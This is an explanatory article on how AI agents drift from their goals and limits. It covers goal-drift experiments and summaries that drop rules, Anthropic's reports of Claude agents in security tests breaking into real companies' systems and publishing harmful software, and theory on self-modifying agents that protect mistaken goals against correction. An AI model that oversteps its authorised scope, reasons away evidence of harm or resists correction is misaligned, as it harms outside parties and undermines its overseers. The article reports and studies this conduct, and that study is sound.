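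Results from everyday work show a similar pattern. According to Faisal, OpenAI has found that its models do worse on tasks its own employees assign than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared real work with the benchmark, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the real-work horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on METR's chart. Silent errors may be one reason, but another may be that real tasks depend on knowledge of the company and earlier conversations, which METR deliberately excludes from its tests.

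On some of METR's newest tasks, no automatic check can distinguish good work from bad. In one, models designed an evaluation for METR's own research, and its staff judged the results. They rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. But METR did not consider any of the designs good enough to use, even though the same generation of models can finish a week of programming. A flawed evaluation still runs and produces a score, so an agent has to notice the flaw itself.

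## Do agents leave their limits when they revise a plan?

Some unnoticed errors concern the limits of the task. When an agent revises its plan, it has to fit the new steps to the goal and restrictions its operator set. It can do this only if that goal and those restrictions are still in its context and it still gives them weight. Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from the goal or restrictions as it works.

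Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage costs without touching customer records. Replanning could take the agent past that limit in at least four ways:

- A sub-goal replaces the goal. The agent decides to delete ten terabytes of files as a first step, and keeps deleting towards that figure after costs have fallen far enough.
- The limit disappears. The harness replaces a long context with a summary, which lists the files still to delete but leaves out the rule about customer records.
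- The agent builds on a false premise. It wrongly concludes that a folder holds test data, and every later plan takes that for granted.
- Small steps change what looks normal. After temporary files, then logs, then old backups, an archive of customers' orders looks like one more item on the list.

### A fund manager with two goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for goal drift with a simulated investment fund. A language model manages the portfolio under standing instructions to pursue one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent receives new prices and buys or sells stocks. One group of stocks serves the agent's goal, and the other serves a competing goal, such as profit.

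The pressure comes from news articles about more successful rivals and emails from unhappy investors and staff. None of these messages contains an order to change the agent's goal. Once the agent starts buying the wrong stocks, it also receives articles praising its new strategy.

The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the available money that the agent puts into the right stocks in the baseline run, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure, then

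$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

An agent that invests 80 per cent correctly in the baseline and 60 per cent under pressure scores 0.2. A second score measures inaction, where the agent buys the right stocks but fails to sell the wrong ones it already owns.

All four models drifted when their instructions only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The more capable models did not drift less. With profit as the goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Adding a few sentences to state that the goal was the agent's only one removed almost all of the drift.

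Those sentences helped much less when the agent had to change course. Another version tested whether a sub-goal takes over by instructing the agent to make money until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 such steps, although it sometimes kept a few old ones. All the models were worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

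Arike and colleagues tried to find out why by replacing the money-making phase with filler text of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then replaced the agent's own earlier turns with meaningless sentences, and drift rose with the number of these sentences. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier turns, much as in self-conditioning. However, most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, revisions are riskiest when they require an agent to stop doing what it has been doing for hours.

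### Drift in newer models

Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps.

The researchers then had other models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept pursuing the wrong goal. Models that reason before acting did better, but some of them identified the right goal and still pursued it poorly. In one test, they put new money into profitable stocks but never sold the green ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every version of the fund simulation. The same problem could affect anyone who has a cheap model start a task and a stronger one finish it.

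The results of a second simulation were more encouraging. The agent sorted patients in an emergency room and was told to put insured patients first, while staff messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. Nearly all the newer models returned to the instructed order after inheriting a queue that departed from it, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The score measures only departure from instructions, not whether they are good, and many people would prefer an agent that departed from them here.

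Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict in programming in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Their agents carried out 12 requests in a row under one standing rule, while the code contained comments arguing against it. When the rule favoured speed over a security check, GPT-5 mini broke it increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth request. When the rule favoured the security check and the comments favoured speed, it rarely broke the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 seldom broke a rule without pressure, but sometimes did when the comments appealed to privacy or security. Grok Code Fast 1 mostly kept to its rules, but under pressure it sometimes exported personal data it had been told to anonymise.

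Some of the comments were written as if they came from a security reviewer or the legal department. An engineer who found such a notice would probably ask a manager which instruction to follow, so these violations may reflect confusion about who is in charge as well as drift. Anyone who can edit the code could also add similar comments to manipulate an agent.

### When a summary drops the rule

An agent can also break a rule because the rule is no longer in its context. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. None did while the rule was still in their context. After the harness had summarised the conversation once, they broke it in 30 per cent of runs, but never when the summary had kept the rule. When the models had never seen the rule, they did what it forbade in 47 per cent of runs.

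The losses were largest for rules that a model could not have learnt in training. Violations of company-specific rules rose by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the company rules in 7 per cent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's.

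Chen used very short summaries, so these rates may be higher than in everyday use. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how many rules summaries lost during long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the harness's instructions explicitly said to keep such constraints. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a lost rule doesn't come back.

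If each remaining rule had about a 31 per cent chance of being dropped at every summary, as it did at the first, an average of 2.9 rules would be gone by the tenth. The models actually lost rules more slowly, probably because they differ so much. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted about half a rule per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

The same researchers examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6 per cent of the descriptions of what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions on how to work and 37 per cent of those on what to leave alone. An agent can work out from its own files what it is building, but a prohibition may appear only in the conversation.

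The harm caused by a missing rule depends on what the agent can do. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated office and technical work, independently varying whether the agent could still see its limits, whether a forbidden action was available, and how urgent the task was. The agent could always finish the task by permitted means. When a forbidden action was available, agents took it in 9 per cent of runs if they could see their limits and in 55 per cent if they could not. Urgency had a smaller effect, raising the rate when limits were out of view from 49 to 61 per cent.

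In ten further tasks, putting the limits back reduced violations from 62 per cent to zero. In one task, the agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a company's software and then wait for a manager's approval. When the summary left out the approval rule, the agent went ahead without approval in all 25 runs. The researchers removed the rules on purpose, so their experiment measures the effect of losing rules but not how often that happens.

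These agents never changed their goal, and a better summary would have prevented most of the violations. This supports the view that much of the problem lies in design. But better summaries would not prevent all rule-breaking, because in the programming tasks that Salle and colleagues studied, agents began cheating before the first summary. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to copy that rule into its notes.

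Summaries can change more than the agent's rules. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), agents that worked from a summary were more likely to continue when they should have stopped. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary rewords the agent's situation, which can make an open question look settled. That would help a false premise persist.

### Security tests that reached real systems

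The most detailed evidence about false premises comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It covers four incidents and seven runs. In each run, a single Claude agent worked actively for roughly 10 to 34 hours. The agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the agents broke into the systems of real organisations.

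| Model | What happened to the original plan | What the agent did to outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It chose a route that depended on a public software library | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the secret on its assigned target | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name, copied user data and deleted some | In the run studied most closely, it lost access |
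| Internal research model | Its target machine shut down automatically | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised the company as real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Entered a third party's system and read one person's details | It used up its token budget |

In three of the four incidents, the agent left the exercise only after its assigned target had disappeared or proved too difficult. The Opus 4.7 agent took about 1,800 actions against the right target before it found the real company. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within 70 actions, then used more than 1,000 to work on obstacles, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

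Unlike the agents in Arike and colleagues' experiment, which drifted from their goal, these agents kept theirs but stretched the limits they were given. Anthropic found no sign that they had aims beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By this account, the agents reasonably mistook real systems for part of a simulation because they had been told in their instructions that there was no internet access.

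By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment calls these biased reasoning and recklessness. It also says the company should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs when the only evidence was what the models had written.

The September assessment also weakens the most hopeful part of the company's July account, which was that the newest of the three models stopped once it recognised a real company. When the researchers re-ran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

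### What each explanation predicts

These re-runs use resampling. The researchers cut a transcript at a chosen action, change something the model has read, and let the same model continue from there many times. If its behaviour changes, the edited evidence influenced it. One weakness of the method is that the earlier steps stay in the context, so the model may simply continue them.

Three explanations seem plausible. The agents may have made an honest error about where they were. They may have engaged in motivated reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. Or they may have misunderstood the scope of the exercise, since nobody had told them which systems they could attack. The explanations make different predictions:

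| Explanation | If signs that the target is real become stronger | If someone says the target is off limits | If a fresh copy of the model sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The agent revises its belief and stops | It stops | The copy makes the same error, given the same background |
| Motivated reasoning | It may admit the possibility but carries on until the evidence is undeniable | It stops, or finds reasons to continue | The copy recognises the system as real more often |
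| Unclear scope | Little changes, because reality was not the issue | It stops | The copy agrees that the system is real |

### Mythos 5 and the evidence it explained away

Mythos 5's behaviour fits motivated reasoning best. The researchers re-ran it from the point where it was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. It then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of runs.

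When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly identified the results as real at only 1 per cent of its actions. It described them as part of the simulation at 72 per cent and didn't raise the question at the rest.

This gap probably overstates the bias. The fresh copies were answering a direct question, and they had not read that the exercise had no internet access. Someone who trusts that statement should need more evidence before rejecting it. Suppose the agent starts out 99 per cent sure that everything is simulated, and each new result is four times as likely on the real internet. After one result, it should put the chance that the internet is real at about 4 per cent:

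$$\frac{1}{99}\times 4 = \frac{4}{99}.$$

After five independent results, the odds are $4^5/99$, or about 10 to 1 in favour of a real internet. The false statement can therefore excuse the early mistakes, but not hundreds of later ones. An agent could argue in its defence that one very good replica explains all the results at once, but it should then test that idea, which Mythos 5 never did systematically.

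As the agent carried out its plan, it became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked about this. Shortly after the agent committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88 per cent of answers. By action 250, the figure was about 15 per cent, and it fell almost to zero after the harness first summarised the context. It rose back to about 40 per cent after the second summary, so a summary can weaken a false premise as well as reinforce it.

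When the model did admit that harm was possible, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of these cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent. Tools for examining the model's internal activity showed weak signs of unexpressed doubts. Anthropic treats those results as inconclusive, and they add little to the behavioural evidence.

### The other models

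Opus 4.7 fits the third explanation better. It answered that the company was real 89 per cent of the time, but also that it had permission 75 per cent of the time. In the re-runs, it acted against the real system in about 69 per cent of cases. Adding a record of a long-established business barely changed that rate. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to 23 per cent, and in almost all of those cases the model only read information without changing anything. A firm note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

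Unclear scope does not fully excuse the model. When the researchers asked who had authorised it to attack a real company, it answered every time that nobody had, but it raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5 per cent of re-runs.

The internal research model showed signs of both honest error and bias. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and found some evidence on both sides, including that a well-known public file was missing. But its reading was biased. It took 31 per cent of the evidence as pointing to a real internet, compared with 66 per cent for a fresh copy of the model. When given only unmistakable evidence that the systems were real, it never attacked them, as honest error would predict, but it always looked for other simulated targets.

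The same model behaved much better when it was allowed to quit. In one repeat of the experiment, the researchers told it that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. It quit in every run within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit when it broke its own target, but the command did not work, and it tried seven more times during the run. Given these attempts to quit, neither agent seems to have been determined to win by any means.

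### Motive or momentum?

The model may partly be continuing whatever it has been doing, although the term "motivated reasoning" suggests that it wants something. To test this, the researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without a reminder, it never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in its context, it stopped in 90 per cent of re-runs, but this fell to 55 per cent after one more turn of its own activity and to 40 per cent after three.

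This resembles the fourth route to drift, in which each step makes the next look ordinary, and the copying that Arike and colleagues found. It can happen without a hidden motive. A single warning at the start of a long task therefore looks like weak protection.

A tendency to continue the existing text can't be the whole cause, though. The researchers gave Mythos 5 and other models the Mythos 5 transcript up to just before the harmful step. Mythos 5 declined to continue in about 23 per cent of cases, while every other model declined in more than half, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined every time. Something about Mythos 5 made it more likely to continue, unless models follow their own past reasoning more readily than another model's. But Opus 5 almost always continued when given the internal model's transcript.

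Training is a plausible cause of the difference. Anthropic built some training tasks that were impossible to complete and rewarded a model for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one trained without them because employees found it more usable. It now calls removing the tasks a mistake. In a later comparison, more training of this kind reduced a biased-reasoning score from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 10. The company still has not found a single root cause.

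### What happened in a replica

A few transcripts can't show how common this behaviour is, so the researchers built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The older Opus 4.7 did so in 22 per cent, so the two newest models did better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 4.7.

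These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another AI was adjusting the scenario to provoke misbehaviour. A more serious limitation is that in every harmful run the model had said, this time correctly, that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Some agents also tried to exceed their limits outside hacking exercises. In coding tasks that an agent could not finish without leaving its restricted environment, Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

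A false statement about internet access can't explain every such case either. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, and Mythos 5 overstepped its scope in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behave better in that test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two possible reasons as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Such awareness could distort the results in either direction, since a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

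## Would a self-modifying agent keep its original goals?

In Anthropic's security tests, the agents stretched their limits but kept their goal. An agent that can modify itself could also change its goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008) argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would try hard to avoid this.

An agent chooses actions, including changes to its goals, by how well they serve the goals it has now. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The changed agent would be content to burn books, but the original agent would regard the change as a disaster if it saw it coming. For the same reason, Omohundro expects advanced agents to be careful with every other change to themselves, since a change that subtly alters their goals does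 damage for the rest of their existence, just as a faster algorithm helps them for that long.

He allows three exceptions, which he considers odd. An agent's goal might refer to its own stored utility function (the formula that scores outcomes). Storing that function might take so much space that the agent deletes parts it doesn't expect to need. Or an agent might adopt a desire for revenge and reveal it to deter attackers.

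None of this depends on whether the goals are good. Omohundro's example of a dangerous machine is a chess robot, which would resist being switched off because it can't win games while off.

### Three ways to judge a change of goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this argument and finds that it fails for two of the three kinds of agent it defines.

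Their agent acts in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation. Its policy $\pi$ is the rule that picks an action from the history $h$ of everything so far, and its utility function $u$ gives each history a score between 0 and 1. The agent discounts later scores by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so the value of a policy is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}u_t\right],$$

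where $u_t$ is the score at step $t$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a point at the next step is worth 0.9 now, and the highest possible value is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

To allow self-modification, Everitt and colleagues make each action a pair, $a = (\check{a}, \pi')$. The first part is what the agent does in the world, and the second is the policy it will use from the next step on. In another version, the agent picks a new utility function, which then determines its policy. The three kinds of agent differ in how they value such an action.

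The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it enter a command that changes its utility function to one that always gives the top score. Suppose that the agent will average 0.5 points per move if it leaves its utility function alone. After the change it would no longer care about chess and would average only 0.1 by the original scoring. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these invented numbers give the following values for all later moves:

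| Agent | Scores later moves by | Expects to follow | Value if it leaves itself alone | Value if it uses the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the two options, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. It computes

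$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(h') + \gamma V^{\pi'}(h')\right],$$

where $h'$ is the history one step later, $u$ is the current utility function and $\pi'$ is the policy it is about to adopt.

The theorem concerns a realistic agent whose first policy, $\pi_1$, is optimal by this measure. At every later step $t$, and for any history $h$ that the agent's own choices lead to,

$$Q_1(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h, \pi_1(h)),$$

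where $Q_1$ uses the original utility function. In words, the agent may have rewritten itself many times, but by its original goals, whatever it does now is worth exactly as much as what the original agent would have done.

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers a policy that would act worse than the original after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so the new policy has a strictly lower expected value than the original. An agent that always picks the best action won't adopt it, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, whose work comes next, later pointed out that the equality holds with probability 1 but not quite without exception.)

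Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that a similar agent would not change its utility function, but his agent modified itself only when doing so was strictly better than not doing so. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition. Their agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster without changing its behavior.

Under the theorem, an agent keeps its original goals even if they are wrong. If designers make a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent that is supposed to learn better values over time may switch off that learning, because a future self with different values would serve its present values less well. The chess agent won't rewrite its utility function, but it might still cheat by tampering with the program that reports who won.

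Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what each modification will do. Today's language-model agents don't calculate expected utilities, and they can add a line to their memory files without working out how it will affect their later decisions. They seem closer to the ignorant agent than to the other two kinds.

### What a small imperfection can do

The theorem also needs an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when a realistic agent falls slightly short of perfection. They defined four such agents:

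- An ε-optimiser has the right goals and beliefs but doesn't always pick the best action. The expected value of its choice is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best available.
- An ε-misaligned agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function differs from the correct one by up to $\varepsilon$.
- An ε-ignorant agent optimises perfectly for the right goals, but the probabilities it gives to observations are off by up to $\varepsilon$.
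- An impatient agent optimises perfectly but discounts the future more heavily than it should.

They then asked how much of the value still available at step $t$ each agent could lose in the worst case. For the ε-optimiser, the expected loss is at most

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

which grows exponentially until nothing is left to lose. For the ε-misaligned agent the limit is

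$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

however long it runs. The table compares them for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, where the most an agent can lose is 10.

| Step | Worst case for the ε-optimiser | Worst case for the ε-misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.2 |

The ε-optimiser starts with a limit 20 times lower. It passes the misaligned agent at about step 30, and by step 67 it may have lost everything.

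The exponential growth comes from discounting. If the agent will lose an amount $\delta$ from step $t$ onwards, that loss counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ in the calculation it makes at step 1. The calculation may be off by at most $\varepsilon$, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \varepsilon$, and dividing by $\gamma^{t-1}$ gives the formula.

Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent that does almost this badly. With the numbers above, it earns the full score for 66 steps and nothing after that. Discounted to step 1, the whole loss is only $0.9^{66} \times 10$, or about 0.0096, which is within the permitted error. Although the limit rises smoothly, this agent fails abruptly, and its record is perfect for the first 66 steps.

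An agent that can't modify itself, and so stays within 0.01 of the best choice at every step, would avoid the collapse. At step 60, it would be seven steps from a loss of about 4.8, far above its 0.01 limit. By then, the self-modifying agent has replaced the decision procedure that would have avoided this loss.

The misaligned agent optimises perfectly, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to it and its error doesn't grow. It protects its slightly wrong utility function as carefully as it would protect the right one. Under that function, it may overvalue the policy it picks by up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and undervalue the best policy by the same amount. These two errors add up to the limit of 0.2. Wrong beliefs and impatience also cause losses that don't grow over time. For an ε-ignorant agent with the same numbers, the limit is about 1.65.

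Wrong goals can still be harmful, because the error $\varepsilon$ has to cover the situation where the utility function is furthest from the truth. If the function is right in every familiar situation but wrong by 0.5 in one unusual case, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the limit is 10, the maximum.

### How far the worst case applies

Tětek and colleagues do not expect every self-modifying agent to do this badly. They studied worst cases to find out whether anyone could guarantee good behaviour. They suggest future work on a model in which large errors are rare, which might give much milder results. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself completely at any step. No current agent can do this, but they argue that one might get close over a long time through many limited changes.

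Discounting matters even more. Someone who discounts the future as steeply as the agent does loses at most 0.01, because the collapse at step 67 barely counts by that person's own measure. The problem arises when designers care about the long run but add a discount for convenience, for example because planning far ahead takes too much computation. The damage comes later if the agent is more patient. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error equally small relative to the maximum, a total loss first becomes possible at step 689.

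The model also leaves out human correction. If people restored the original agent every 20 steps, and it was again within 0.01 of the best choice each time, the worst case would never exceed about 0.07. Tětek and colleagues see their result as a reason for more research on agents that people can correct. But people can't count on the agent to cooperate, because a realistic agent whose goals have already changed would try to protect the new ones.

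### Proving a change before making it

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design that, as Everitt and colleagues describe it, can rewrite any part of its own code at any step, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. It uses its current utility function to judge every rewrite, including changes to that function, so it should keep its goals for the reason Omohundro gave.

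Proofs of this kind are very hard to find for complicated programs, and a Gödel machine that finds none stays as it is. Its modern namesakes, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and the system that Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, instead choose changes by measured or estimated performance.

Logic also limits what an agent can prove when it tries to replace the part of itself that does the proving. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 draft about "tiling agents", whose properties repeat from one version to the next like the pattern on a tiled floor.

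Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs. It can't check every future action in advance, because a successor whose every move it could predict would be no cleverer than itself. It therefore needs a general argument:

1. The successor will act only if $T$ proves that the action is safe.
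2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can't prove the second line, which says that everything $T$ proves is true. $\Box P$ means "$T$ proves $P$". By Löb's theorem (1955), if $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$, then $T$ also proves $P$. If $T$ could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove $\Box(0=1) \rightarrow 0=1$, and therefore also $0 = 1$. A consistent system can't prove $0 = 1$, so no consistent system of this kind can prove the second line, even if it is true.

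The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system, if $T$ can prove that system sound. But the same limit would apply to that successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before. An agent with this problem refuses to upgrade, which isn't dangerous in itself. The risk is that its designers will relax the proof requirement to get a more capable agent, and lose the guarantee that the proof provided.

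### Trusting a successor without proof

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that reason with probabilities and so don't need certainty. It builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self when given the chance. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation they would face. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

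A self-modification can be seen as forcing the later agent to respond in a particular way to some observation. If results depend only on what the agent does, this is worth the same as staying unmodified and choosing that response when the time comes. The unmodified agent will then choose a response that is at least as good by its own estimate, so it gains nothing by forcing one now.

The assumptions are strong. Each modification can change only one response and cannot set off further modifications, whereas a change to a model's weights can alter many responses. The agent must also know how good its best future action will be before it knows which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call their results mathematical sketches and expect that more realistic versions will need a theory of agents with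 limited computing power. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

Goertzel's *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) would instead give the agent an extra goal of keeping its main goals stable, or of letting them change only slowly. By the contraction mapping theorem, the goals eventually settle if each revision moves them by at most a fixed fraction $c < 1$ of the previous movement. If the first revision moves them a distance $d$, the total movement can't exceed $d/(1-c)$, so with $c = 0.5$ the goals never end up more than $2d$ from where they started. It is hard to ensure that every revision shrinks by this much, since the agent making the revisions may be as imperfect as an ε-optimiser.

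### Testing changes instead of proving them

An automatic gate, such as a set of tests, often decides whether to accept a change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if agents can be any program, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

To see why, suppose that a perfect gate exists and that the current agent fails some task. Someone could write a new agent that runs the gate on itself, then fails the task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Moser and colleagues also rule out a gate that makes random choices and has at least a two-thirds chance of being right about every change.

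Few real updates are designed to contradict the test that evaluates them, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem (1953). Developers can also avoid the problem by accepting that some good changes will be rejected. A gate that rejects every change never approves a harmful one, and a very strict gate rarely does, while still letting some improvements through. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends Rice's theorem to whether a property will survive an agent's changes to itself, and concludes that no general procedure can decide this. Adding AI overseers raises the same question about the overseers.

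If a gate tests a limited number of candidates, each for a limited time, it can find an improvement whenever one is available. But the guarantee then covers only the score within that time. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the limited score and lowers the true one. As a hypothetical example, if the test covers only a delivery agent's first ten minutes, each update might make those minutes more efficient by skipping work that prevents delays in the second hour. There is a similar gap in the case of the agent that collapses at step 67, because its failure is too far ahead to count for much in the calculation at step 1.

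A change can also improve an agent's score but leave it unable to learn. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe an agent that sorts points on a line into two groups and switches to a more flexible curve whenever this raises its own measure of success. With 20 examples, a polynomial of degree 19 can reproduce any sorting, even a random one, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent will sort the twenty-first point correctly. They prove that the agent is guaranteed to learn from any source of data only if there is a single limit on the flexibility of all the models its changes could lead to. They therefore recommend accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps the model's flexibility below a cap that depends on how much data the agent has.

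*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this result to human correction. An agent that has made itself too flexible may fit every correction it receives without learning the general lesson. For example, if someone corrects it for deleting one customer's records, it might learn only to leave that customer's records alone.

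## What happens when agents update their own memory, tools and prompts?

Today's agents keep changes to themselves that seem to have worked, without proving anything about them. An agent does a task, receives feedback, changes a memory entry, tool or prompt, and starts its next task with that change in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides the change into three steps: the agent proposes possible updates, selects one (or none), and saves it. Selection depends on an estimate of each update's usefulness, such as a test score or a customer's rating. There may also be a safety check, but it covers only the requirements somebody thought to include.

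Success on one task doesn't show that an update should apply to other tasks. For example, an agent might learn to skip the confirmation message when it books meeting rooms, which is harmless, but save this as a general rule and later skip the confirmation before a bank transfer.

Qualities such as caution can decay if nobody tests for them when selecting updates. Suppose each update has a 5 per cent chance of weakening an agent's caution. After 20 updates, the chance that at least one has done so is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. If a safety test caught nine in ten of the harmful updates, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Some updates might strengthen caution by luck, but an agent that already refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests has much more room to get worse than to improve. Selection can also favour less cautious agents, because an agent that stops to ask questions may finish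 fewer tasks.

### Memory

Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that result from an agent's self-improvement. They looked for it separately in memory, tools, workflow and model weights.

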